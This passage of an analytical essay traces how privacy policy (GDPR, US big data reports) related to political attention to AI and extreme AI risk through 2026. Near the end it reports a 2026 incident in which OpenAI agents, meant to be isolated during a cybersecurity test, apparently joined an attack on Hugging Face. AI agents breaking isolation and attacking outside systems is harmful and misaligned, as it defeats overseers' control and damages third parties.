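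Apple's dispute with the FBI reinforced the focus on privacy. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and investigators recovered an iPhone the husband had used. On 16 February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode without the phone erasing its contents. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, refused in an open letter, arguing that such a tool would endanger all iPhone users. Donald Trump called for a boycott of Apple three days after the order. In a Pew poll taken that week, 51 per cent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 per cent thought it should not.

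The FBI director and Apple's chief lawyer appeared before a House committee on 1 March. Obama discussed the question at a festival in Texas on 11 March, between the second and third games of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. On 28 March the FBI dropped the case because someone else had found a way into the phone. Within six weeks the dispute had drawn in a president, a leading candidate, a congressional committee and the courts. Congress did not hold a general hearing on AI until the end of November.

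This kind of attention did not produce a law on commercial data. In October 2016 American regulators adopted rules requiring internet providers to get customers' consent before sharing their browsing histories. Republicans in Congress voted to repeal the rules the following March, and Trump signed the repeal in April. Many members of both parties have supported a general privacy law in principle, but lawyers at the American firm Willkie note that bills tend to stall over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and who should enforce it.

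The American case shows that a scandal alone was not enough to produce the European result. Before the scandal began, the EU already had a binding right to data protection, a network of regulators and a bill well into the legislative process. California, where campaigners could put a proposal directly to voters, came closer to the European result in June 2018, a month after the GDPR began to apply. According to the law journal article *The California Consumer Privacy Act*, legislators passed that act to keep a stricter version off the ballot.

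### The digital strategies of 2015 and 2016

Privacy was less dominant in the plans that governments and candidates wrote for the digital economy. The European Commission published its Digital Single Market strategy on 6 May 2015 and claimed that it could add €415 billion a year to the European economy. Most of its 16 initiatives are about matters such as cross-border shopping, parcel delivery, copyright, value added tax and telecommunications. One is a review of the rules on privacy in electronic communications, and the Commission also urged the other institutions to finish the GDPR quickly. None is about AI, and the closest is one on cloud computing and the free movement of data.

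Hillary Clinton published a technology plan on 28 June 2016. One of its five main headings covers privacy together with rules for innovation. The others cover education and jobs in technology, broadband, American leadership abroad, and digital government. AI has no heading of its own, and Clinton later regretted saying so little about it in her campaign. Trump published no comparable plan.

Counting headings is a rough measure, because officials could support machine learning under research, data or jobs. But headings show what the Commission and Clinton's staff considered worth announcing, and neither plan had one for AI. The plans also resemble the digital agendas of 2010 more than the press coverage of 2013 would suggest. Broadband and online trade still filled most of the official strategies, although privacy was the leading issue in the courts, the press and the EU's most contested digital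 law.

### Cambridge Analytica and the start of the GDPR

The last scandal came too late to affect the GDPR's contents. On 17 March 2018 newspapers in Britain and the United States reported that Cambridge Analytica, which had worked for Trump's campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz app, which also collected information about their friends. Facebook later put the number of people affected at up to 87 million.

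The EU had adopted the GDPR almost two years before the scandal, so the scandal mainly affected how people received the law. Hildén writes that the GDPR "could not have received a better introduction". Before March, many companies had seen it as an expensive European formality. Two months later, Good Authority noted, Facebook and Microsoft were promising Americans some version of its rights. Unlike Snowden's disclosures, the scandal also gave American politicians a privacy story in which a company was plainly the main culprit.

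Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before more than 40 senators on 10 April and before a House committee the next day. On 22 May, three days before the GDPR began to apply, he answered questions from leading members of the European Parliament. The senators had summoned him mainly over his company's handling of personal data, but they also asked about terrorist propaganda and hate speech on Facebook. He told them repeatedly that AI would help find and remove such content, though he thought the tools for hate speech might need another five to ten years.

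## Whether privacy displaced AI, absorbed it or prepared the way for it

Zuckerberg's testimony about both personal data and AI is compatible with three different accounts of how the two issues were related:

- **Displacement.** Privacy took time, staff or public attention that AI would otherwise have had. If so, there should be traces of AI work that officials dropped or postponed, such as a cancelled hearing.
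- **Absorption.** Officials handled AI as part of privacy, under privacy's name and rules. If so, documents about data from before 2016 should discuss learning systems and the harm they do, though perhaps in other words.
- **Preparation.** Work on privacy made it easier to regulate AI later. If so, privacy's people, concepts and laws should reappear in AI regulation.

More than one of these can be true. Policymakers could have treated biased lending software as a privacy problem in 2014, and work on privacy could still have helped Europe write an AI law in 2021. The answer may also differ between AI's nearer harms and extreme AI risk.

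### What AI had to lose

Before 2016, AI was barely on the political agenda, so privacy had little to displace. Congress had no AI hearings to replace with hearings on privacy, and the European Commission's digital strategy of May 2015 had no AI initiative to cut to make room for the GDPR.

The European Parliament is the best place to look for competition between privacy and AI, because its members worked on both at once. The civil liberties committee led on the GDPR. The legal affairs committee had given its opinion on the GDPR in 2013, and it began work on robotics while the GDPR was still being negotiated. The two subjects therefore competed little for the same committee's time.

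Mentions of AI in legislatures also suggest that privacy did not displace it. Privacy was at its most prominent in the spring of 2018, with the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the start of the GDPR. If the two issues were competing for a fixed amount of attention, mentions of AI should have fallen that year. Instead, they apparently peaked in 2018 in the British and Canadian parliaments and were still rising in Congress. Unease about large technology companies may have drawn attention to both issues, so this doesn't prove that privacy took no attention away from AI.

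Privacy research did not take money from AI research either. American agencies were spending about $77 million a year on privacy research in 2014, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014). In 2015 they spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research. Most of the AI money presumably went into making systems more capable, so the comparison does not show how much anyone worried about them.

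A subtler version of displacement is harder to rule out. Political leaders may have been bound to worry about some aspect of technology, and privacy may have taken the attention that AI would otherwise have received. After Snowden's disclosures, President Obama had several of his most senior officials spend 90 days studying data. Without Snowden, he might have asked them to study AI, but he might equally have asked for no such study. A memo showing that someone proposed work on AI and was told that privacy came first would be direct evidence of displacement. So would a set of transcripts from 2012 to 2018 in which mentions of AI fell whenever mentions of privacy rose.

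Existing research on agendas does not fill this gap. Jennings and colleagues did not study privacy's effect on other issues, the AI Index did not count mentions of privacy, and the figures in *Meeting the Coming Wave* are too recent.

Calo had the opposite worry, that attention to an "AI apocalypse" might push aside nearer problems, including privacy. He called the possible result an "AI Policy Winter", a phrase he borrowed from the information scientist Solon Barocas, but he had no figures either.

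### AI under the name of big data

The evidence that privacy absorbed AI is much better, and most of it comes from the White House. On 17 January 2014, in a speech about reforming American electronic spying, Obama asked his counsellor John Podesta to lead a review of big data. Podesta worked with the secretaries of commerce and energy, Obama's science adviser John Holdren and economic adviser Jeffrey Zients. They held three conferences at universities, met hundreds of people from companies, universities and campaign groups, and published their report on 1 May.

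Podesta set out to learn whether existing privacy laws were good enough, according to PBS, but his group came across a problem it had not expected: civil rights leaders told the White House about employers who mapped where job applicants lived and rated them accordingly. A coalition of civil rights groups had just published principles covering automated decisions as well as surveillance. Upturn's *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future*, by the coalition's technical advisers, later collected examples for the many officials and companies that asked for them.

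Podesta's group concluded that big data could do harm "beyond damages to privacy", above all through discrimination. In a box explaining algorithms, they described "learning algorithms", which change as they process more data and which already chose what people saw online. The results could look scientifically objective while hiding prejudice. The group was describing machine learning, and critics would soon make the same complaint about AI.

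One of their examples was a study which found that web searches for names common among black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements containing the word "arrest", though the researcher could not determine why. Another was a federal database for checking whether new employees could legally work, which had wrongly failed to confirm 0.3 per cent of citizens at the first attempt, but 2.1 per cent of non-citizens. In Boston, the developers of a phone app that detected potholes realised it would send repair crews to richer districts, where more people had smartphones, so they gave it to the city's road inspectors first.

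The Executive Office of the President also doubted that consent, the usual basis of privacy law, could work for such systems. People cannot meaningfully agree to uses of their data that nobody has thought of yet. The Office suggested putting more responsibility on the organisations that use data and less on the individuals who click "agree".

The formal recommendations were narrower than the analysis of the problem. Five of the six concerned privacy or data protection, and these included a consumer privacy law, a national rule on data breaches and better protection for e-mail. The sixth was that civil rights and consumer agencies should acquire the technical expertise to detect discrimination. The phrase "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the policy chapter or the recommendations.

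On the day the White House published Podesta's report, a British newspaper printed the warning about advanced AI by Russell and three physicists, including Hawking. Both documents concerned machines that learn. Two cabinet secretaries backed Podesta's report, which did not discuss people losing control of such machines.

Two more reports followed. The first, in February 2015, was about companies that charge different customers different prices. The second, the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2016), came out in May and was about algorithms and civil rights. By then the vocabulary was changing. The report's outline, as reprinted on Data Science Central, a website for data analysts, has a section on the design of algorithmic systems "and machine learning". According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and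 Civil Rights Report* (2016), the case studies came from lending, hiring, higher education and criminal justice. The main proposal, according to Nextgov's *White House* (2016), was that designers should build equal opportunity into their systems from the start.

In the same week, the White House announced four workshops on AI. From then on it treated AI as a separate subject with its own reports, so in Washington privacy had absorbed AI for about two years. Some of the same people worked on both privacy and AI. Holdren signed the big data report of 2014 and the AI report of October 2016. Ed Felten, who led the AI work, had been the first chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer privacy, and in 2013 had given expert evidence against the NSA's collection of telephone records.

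### Privacy groups take up AI

Campaigners moved from privacy to AI in much the same way. In 2014 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington group, joined others in asking Obama for "algorithmic transparency", meaning that organisations should reveal how their automated systems reach decisions. EPIC's *White House Report on "Big Data" Explores Price Discrimination, Opaque Decisionmaking* (2015) lists this among the privacy protections the groups wanted, alongside consumers' control of their data. When the Senate held its general hearing on AI in November 2016, EPIC made the same request, this time as a proposal about AI.

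EPIC also presented some of its court cases as AI cases. Its *Congress to Examine Artificial Intelligence* lists disputes over drone surveillance, the scoring of travellers at the American border, secret software for analysing DNA evidence, and Toyota cars. The Toyota suit was mainly about whether hackers could take over the computers in ordinary vehicles. EPIC put "AI" in quotation marks. The cases suggest that a lawyer could work for years on what people later called AI policy without using the term.

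In an October 2016 article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, *Why artificial intelligence may be the next big privacy trend*, Jerome wrote that machine learning might be the "heir apparent to big data" among the profession's buzzwords. He expected worries about fairness and accountability to carry over from big data to machine learning. But he admitted that privacy was not a major focus of the White House's new AI report, and he said that Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, was no imminent threat. The article is good evidence that privacy specialists wanted to take on AI, but weaker evidence that anyone in government had given them responsibility for it.

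Privacy absorbed part of AI, mainly the systems used to judge or watch individuals. When the World Economic Forum said in 2017 that machine learning "comes under governance related to the use of data", it was referring only to uses such as translation and search. Diplomats, labour economists and product standards bodies dealt with other parts of AI. Calo counted privacy as one of five areas of AI policy, along with justice, the use of force, safety and the displacement of labour.

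That part remained with privacy groups after 2016. *Digital Decisions* (2018), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, another Washington group, warns of automated systems that deny people jobs, credit or benefits without explanation or appeal. It quotes the White House's 2014 finding in support.

In October 2018, a coalition organised by EPIC issued guidelines for AI at a meeting of the world's data protection regulators in Brussels. Most of the guidelines concerned fairness, accuracy and secret profiling, but one would oblige an institution to shut down an AI system once people could no longer control it. Privacy campaigners could evidently address the loss of human control when they wrote about AI explicitly, whereas the big data reports had not led officials to consider it.

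### Automated decisions in the GDPR

European law treated automated decisions as a data protection matter long before the AI revival. A French law of 1978 forbade officials and companies to base certain judgements about people solely on an automated profile. The EU put a similar rule into its 1995 directive and carried it over, with changes, into Article 22 of the GDPR. The article is therefore strong evidence that privacy policy absorbed AI, but not that legislators were responding to Hawking or Bostrom.

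Under Article 22, a person has the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions with legal effects, such as the loss of a welfare benefit, and decisions with similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. It also covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess traits such as a person's health, reliability or performance at work.

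The right has three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent to make an automated decision about a person must let that person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The rules are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

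Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a bank employee really reconsiders each refusal, however much the bank's program influenced her. In guidelines completed in February 2018, the EU's data protection regulators tried to stop companies from avoiding the article through token reviews. They said that an employee who routinely approves the program's answer does not count as human involvement, and that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

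People disagreed about whether the GDPR also gave them a right to an explanation. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it did, and the idea spread quickly. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the binding articles contain no right to have a particular decision explained. The European Parliament had wanted the articles to include one, but the negotiators left it in the preamble, which guides judges without binding them. The articles do require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025 the Court of Justice interpreted those words broadly and ruled that people can demand to know the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data.

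Article 22 thus addressed a real AI problem years before most governments had an AI policy. But it protects people individually, helping those who know that a machine has made a decision about them and have the energy to object.

### A harmful system that uses no personal data

Suppose a power company lets a learning program decide each hour which power stations run and how much spare capacity to keep ready. The program uses voltages, fuel prices and weather forecasts, and its designers reward it for keeping costs down. It learns to keep very little spare capacity, because spare capacity is expensive and rarely needed. One cold evening a cable fails, a city loses power for two days, and people die in unheated homes.

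An official applying data protection law to this system would ask the same questions as they would about a bank's lending program, but the results would be very different.

| Question | Program that refuses loans | Program that runs the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Whose personal data does it use? | The applicant's | Nobody's |
| What is the legal ground for using the data? | Usually a contract or consent | The question does not arise |
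| Does it profile anyone? | Yes | No |
| Does it make a decision about a particular person? | Yes | No, though it affects a whole city |
| Can the people affected demand human review? | Yes, if no one properly reviewed the decision | No |
| Can the data protection regulator act? | Yes | No |

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so the official would have to stop at the first row. The wider concern with discrimination in the big data reports helps a little more. It might lead someone to ask whether the program cuts off poor districts before rich ones, though a program that blacked out every district equally would still pass that test.

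Three questions might have saved lives: what the designers told the program to achieve, whether they tested it in rare conditions, and whether an engineer could overrule it in time. These resemble Stuart Russell's questions about a machine with a badly chosen goal. The example shows that the most active part of digital policy in 2015 had no reason to ask them. It does not show that nobody was responsible, because an energy regulator could ask them without any theory of AI. Calo classed a real example of this kind, trading programs that can destabilise a stock market, under safety rather than privacy.

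Privacy specialists and people who worried about extreme AI risk both feared machines that do their job too well. Calo observed that other AI problems usually involve machines that work badly, while privacy problems arise when the machine does its job "only too well", for example by inferring from someone's purchases a fact she has told nobody. Bostrom's paperclip machine also does its job too well. But privacy specialists worried about what a company or government would do with the machine's results. In Bostrom's example, there may be no company or government left in control, and the machine needs nobody's personal data to do its damage.

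Calo also thought the privacy debate had shifted over the previous decade from individuals' control of their data to the power that institutions gain by knowing so much about people. This broader idea of privacy includes political manipulation and the advantage of the few companies with enough data to train the best systems. It still depends on information about people, so it would not cover a program that runs the power grid.

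### From the GDPR to the AI Act

EU leaders first asked for a European approach to AI in October 2017, and in the same passage they asked for a high level of data protection. The European Commission published its answer on 25 April 2018, one month before the GDPR began to apply. The Commission wanted public and private investment in AI to total at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. It also promised ethical guidelines and presented the GDPR, including the rules on automated decisions, as a basis for public trust in AI. Europe's first general AI policy therefore built on its privacy law, though more of the policy was about funding and competition with the United States and China.

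In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts to write the guidelines. They included Fanny Hidvégi of the digital rights group Access Now and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER and the Future of Life Institute. The guidelines of April 2019 set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including privacy, human oversight and technical safety.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Several of its features look familiar from the GDPR:

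- It applies to foreign companies that serve the European market.
- The largest fines depend on a company's worldwide turnover, up to 7 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under the GDPR.
- Designers must make it possible for people to oversee high-risk systems, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation.
- Public bodies and some companies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, and can build on the assessment they have already made under the GDPR.

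Features that the AI Act shares with the GDPR did not necessarily come from it. Both laws set fines by turnover, for instance, but the EU had done so in competition law decades before the GDPR. The AI Act's assessment of fundamental rights more clearly came from the GDPR, because the Act refers to the GDPR's version.

More ideas than people carried over from the GDPR to the AI Act. Viviane Reding and Jan Philipp Albrecht, the GDPR's main champions, had both left the EU institutions before the Commission proposed the AI Act. But Axel Voss, who had negotiated the GDPR for the Parliament's largest group, wrote the Parliament's general report on AI in 2022. The data protection regulators also stayed involved, calling in June 2021 for a ban on using AI to recognise people's faces in public places. The final Act restricts police use of live face recognition but does not ban it completely.

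In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius showed that the draft AI Act took its main structure mostly from EU product safety law rather than privacy law. Product safety law dates from the 1980s and covers goods such as toys and lifts. It requires the manufacturer to assess the product, keep technical records and attach a mark to show that it meets the rules. The Commission's digital department wrote the draft, not the justice department that had produced the GDPR. The treaty article on data protection is the legal basis for only a few rules on biometric systems, and the rest of the Act is based on the EU's power to regulate its internal market.

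Because the AI Act takes a product safety approach, it can cover the software that runs the electricity grid. Software that keeps the electricity supply safe counts as high-risk whether or not it uses personal data. Its maker has to manage the risks, test it and provide for human oversight. If the EU had only extended the GDPR, the law would not have covered such software when it used no personal data.

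Recent scholarship only partly supports the idea that privacy prepared the way for AI. In *Governing AI Decision‐Making*, Mark and Morison (2025) compared how the United States, the EU and China define the problem of algorithmic decisions, using documents from 2020 to early 2025. In their reading, Americans see a gap in innovation, Europeans a lack of trust, and the Chinese government a risk to stability. The European concern with trust fits the Commission's use of the GDPR in 2018, although they did not trace it back that far. They also found that all three began to soften their rules after 2024. If governments that defined the problem so differently moved in the same direction, the wish to compete probably limited Europe's choices more than its inheritance from privacy policy did.

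Mark and Morison note that automated decisions became an early target of AI regulation in the American states as well. The clearest example is California, where the agency that enforces the state's privacy law completed rules on automated decisions in 2025. But even for privacy problems, privacy law was weaker preparation for AI than its supporters had hoped. In a 2025 article, the American legal scholar Daniel Solove argued that AI mostly intensifies old privacy problems and that existing laws had never dealt with them well.

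Data protection law gave European regulators a way to act on AI while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks. The authority asked whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data, whether it checked users' ages, and whether its answers about people were accurate. No other kind of European regulator could have moved so fast. But the authority had jurisdiction only because the training data contained information about people, and it had no power to ask what a more capable model might be able to do.

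The Commission's 2021 draft similarly dealt mainly with particular uses, such as hiring, lending and policing. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Years of treating AI as a matter of decisions about individuals may have contributed to this omission. Product safety law is at least as likely a cause, because under it manufacturers assess a product for its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose.

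The Council and the Parliament added rules for such models during the negotiations. The strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The EU presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computing power, whatever data the developer used. The preamble mentions the danger that a model might escape human control or copy itself. These provisions brought extreme AI risk into European law, and they drew little on the GDPR.

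## Testing the explanations against AI's later rise

In November 2023, ministers and several heads of government met in England to discuss whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a question that hardly any leader had raised in 2015. The next month, EU negotiators agreed the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Each explanation for the earlier lack of attention implies a different reason for it to end. If crises kept AI off the agenda, attention should have risen once they eased. If the evidence was too weak, attention should have risen when the evidence improved. If the warnings came from the wrong people, it should have risen when better-placed people repeated them, and if the focus on privacy displaced AI risk, it should have risen when privacy became less of a priority.

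Political attention to AI rose only once, and several of these conditions changed within months of each other. The test can therefore rule out some explanations more easily than it can confirm one.

### Two stages of growth

Legislators' interest in AI grew in two stages, and the first came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Most of the figures below come from the annual *AI Index Report*, published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The count of laws is from the 2023 edition, the mentions in Congress are from the 2022 edition, and the witnesses and regulations are from the 2026 edition. The last row is from *Meeting the Coming Wave*.

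| Measure | 2015–2017 | 2019–2022 | 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws containing "artificial intelligence" in 127 countries | 1 in 2016 | 37 in 2022 | No comparable figure |
| Mentions of AI in bills and reports of the US Congress | About 17 in 2015–2016 | 506 in 2019–2020 | No comparable figure |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 5 in 2017 | 18 in 2022 | 131 in 2023, 102 in 2025 |
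| US federal regulations on AI | 1 in 2016 | | 58 in 2025 |
| AI's share of speech in 33 parliaments | | | 1.06% in 2023, 1.70% in early 2026 |

The count of laws is broad because it includes any law containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". It included a Kyrgyz law on a park for creative industries and a Philippine law that created a commission on education. Even so, only 31 of the 127 countries had passed such a law by the end of 2022. Stanford HAI's newest count can't be used to extend this series, because it covers only the G20 countries and relies on a different database. By that count, the G20 countries passed no AI laws in 2016 and 11 in 2025.

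Much of the first stage concerned growth. Canada launched the first national AI strategy in March 2017, and 61 other countries had followed by the end of 2022, 26 of them in 2019. Stanford HAI defines such a strategy as a document that aims to support AI's development and get the most benefit from it. The early laws had similar purposes. Canada's budget act of 2017 provided $125 million for AI research, and a British act of 2020 let the exams regulator explore using AI in marking. This is what one would expect if governments had taken up AI mainly as an economic opportunity, and it is weak evidence about whether they had become more afraid of it.

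The second stage was more abrupt. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose sevenfold in one year. American agencies issuing rules on AI increased from 17 in 2022 to 21 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. Attention to AI grew more steadily in other countries' legislatures. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024.

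### Other dangers did not recede

Worse crises followed those of 2015. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and that October consumer prices in the eurozone were more than 10 per cent higher than a year before. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Less than four weeks later, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Governments addressed extreme AI risk despite these emergencies, so the Greek debt and refugee crises are not enough to explain why they did not do so in 2015.

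Crises evidently don't prevent attention to a new problem, but they may delay it by a year or so. In 81 legislatures, mentions of AI fell from 1,547 in 2021 to 1,340 in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine and inflation was sharpest. Members of the US Congress proposed 88 bills on AI in 2022, down from 134. The dip was modest, and members usually propose more bills in the first year of a two-year Congress, as 2021 was. Congress also passed nine AI bills in 2022, after passing three in each of the previous four years.

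Voters were still worried about older dangers too. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about five threats for *International Opinion on Global Threats*. The median share who saw each as a major threat was 72 per cent for false information online, 70 per cent for the global economy, 69 per cent for terrorism, 67 per cent for climate change and 60 per cent for infectious disease. The share worried about the global economy had risen in 21 countries since 2017.

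Pew's list of threats still did not include AI more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Some people who feared AI may have expressed that fear in their answer about false information, which chatbots can easily produce. But governments had already held three international summits on AI by then, which weakens the idea that politicians could take up AI only under pressure from the public.

Experts in the World Economic Forum's network did come to rank AI higher, at least for the long term. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 1,300 people, lists "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as a separate risk. It ranked eighth for 2026, 30th over two years and fifth over ten years. None of the other 32 risks rose as far between the two-year and ten-year rankings.

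These results look contradictory because they come from different questions. For 2026, each respondent picked one top risk, and 4 per cent picked AI, compared with 18 per cent for economic confrontation between states and 14 per cent for armed conflict. For the longer horizons, the Forum ranked risks by severity scores, so a risk can rank low even if a minority of respondents are worried about it.

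The World Economic Forum thinks AI ranked 30th because respondents see its dangers as fairly distant or count them under other risks, such as war and misinformation. Its older surveys covered the next ten years, so AI's fifth place in the ten-year ranking is the closest comparison. AI has risen in the rankings since 2016, when the broader category that included it was outside the top five, though some of the rise may come from giving AI its own entry.

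### Better evidence and better messengers came together

ChatGPT gave leaders better evidence about how soon highly capable machines might arrive. AlphaGo could only play Go, but any minister could ask ChatGPT about almost any subject and get a fluent answer. However, ChatGPT did not show that a highly capable machine would pursue a badly chosen goal against people's wishes, which was the disputed part of Bostrom's argument.

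Evidence that only specialists could appreciate had much less effect. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT that could already write passable essays, but no head of government called a summit about it. Expert forecasts do not explain the timing either. Researchers brought their median date for human-level AI forward to 2047 in a survey in autumn 2023, after Sunak had announced his summit. If weak evidence was the obstacle, a product that politicians could try for themselves removed it.

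The people delivering the warning changed in the same months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful language models. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about AI's dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

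In 2016 Hassabis was among those who thought it was too early for any AI policy. Rodney Brooks had said that Musk didn't work in AI, but these signatories did.

Ursula von der Leyen encountered the argument both before and after this change. She was on the advisory board of the Forum's 2015 report, and in September 2023, as president of the European Commission, she quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament. The argument had barely changed in those eight years, but by 2023 she had seen what chatbots could do, and the people who built them had endorsed the warning. It is impossible to tell from her speech which of the two mattered more.

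The two causes were also connected, because better evidence had made Hinton one of the best messengers. He said that recent language models had made him expect human-level AI much sooner than before.

Before 2022, expert warnings and large technical advances had each appeared without the other, though neither case is a clean test. The 2015 open letter had the support of Hinton, Bengio and DeepMind's founders, but it was mild and governments did little. GPT-3 was a large technical advance, but few prominent researchers talked of extinction when it appeared, and governments again did little. When the two later occurred together, each probably made the other more effective, since a minister who has used a laboratory's product gives more weight to a warning from its head.

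Those who warned of AI's dangers had also begun to ask for specific decisions, whereas in 2015 they had mainly asked for research money. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should have an agency to license the most capable models. Congress did not create one, but in October President Biden signed an executive order that included reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. This third change coincided with the other two, and its effect is just as hard to isolate.

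### Who led the debate after ChatGPT

In Sweden, at least, politicians were slow to join the public debate about AI even in 2023. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion articles that were actually about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people in business 15 and politicians 14.

Three readers then sorted the articles by the main kind of risk each discussed. They classed 11 as about long-term risk, meaning hypothetical dangers or threats to humanity's existence. No politician or computer scientist wrote any of these. The academics who did were mostly mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and one mathematician wrote four articles. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased much more than those about long-term ones.

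The sample is small, and it ends a week before the Bletchley summit. Politicians can also influence policy without writing for newspapers, and Bruinsma and colleagues note that much of Sweden's AI regulation comes from the EU. Still, the articles suggest that warnings of extinction could become familiar to newspaper readers without any politician taking them up.

Companies gained influence in Washington while academics lost it. According to Stanford HAI, industry supplied 13 per cent of the witnesses at AI hearings in 2017–2018 and 37 per cent in 2025, while the share from universities fell from 26 to 15 per cent. Legislators were hearing more from people who knew the latest systems well and had the most money at stake. The extinction statement drew some of its authority from the same group, and their commercial interests gave sceptics a new reason to doubt it.

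### AI grew alongside privacy

If privacy had displaced AI, attention to AI should have grown as interest in privacy declined. At first, the two seem to have risen together. Stanford HAI tracked papers on AI policy from 55 American organisations and found that "privacy, safety, and security" was one of the leading topics in 2021. In 2022 it dropped to fourth, behind industry and regulation, innovation, and government.

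That category combines privacy with two other subjects, so it is only a rough guide. But legislators also kept discussing AI in terms close to data protection. In 2022 Kohei Otsuka, a member of Japan's upper house, argued that AI combined with the internet allowed people to be scored and discriminated against, and he wanted the constitution to protect basic data rights. A Spanish law that year called for public bodies to consider bias and transparency in the algorithms they use to make decisions.

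The mix of subjects in Congress was different. Between 2017 and 2025, hearings on general AI governance had 113 witnesses and those on national security had 74, while those on privacy and legal questions had far fewer. AI had its own hearings, which did not depend on privacy. These counts do not measure the total attention privacy received, so a small displacement effect remains possible, but they show no sign that attention to AI could rise only after attention to privacy fell.

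### Whether leaders respond to demonstrated harm

Leaders met at Bletchley before any AI system had caused a disaster, so they did not need to see demonstrated harm before paying attention to AI risk. The summer of 2026 is a different test, because by then an AI system had done damage outside its makers' control.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its agents were probably responsible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

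Several leaders acted within 12 weeks. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). Two days later the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

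The order of events suggests that the attack helped, but other causes are plausible. Amodei had published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to pace its progress, and the American and Chinese governments already had reasons to discuss a technology they compete in. The Security Council had held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, three years before the attack.

The American response to the attack on Hugging Face was also weaker than Biden's 2023 order, which was issued before any such incident. That order set reporting requirements for advanced models. Trump revoked it in January 2025 and chose a voluntary accord after the attack. A president's general view of regulation therefore seems to have affected the response more than the demonstrated harm did. By early October 2026, Congress had had less than three months to respond, so it is too soon to say whether the attack will lead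 to a law.

### How much of the attention concerns extreme risk

As AI has drawn more attention, extreme AI risk has drawn some too, but much less than the overall figures suggest. The Bletchley declaration dealt directly with catastrophe, but the Paris summit in February 2025 ended with a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg found that the share of parliamentary speeches on AI that concerned employment, skills or working conditions rose from 18.0 per cent in 2023 to 33.8 per cent in early 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2 per cent were to adopt or invest in AI, and 21.8 per cent were to regulate or restrict it. Members of governing parties were more likely than opposition members to present AI as an opportunity.

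Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about extreme AI risk, and their data ends in April 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. Their search terms also included automation, so a speech about factory robots could count as one about AI.

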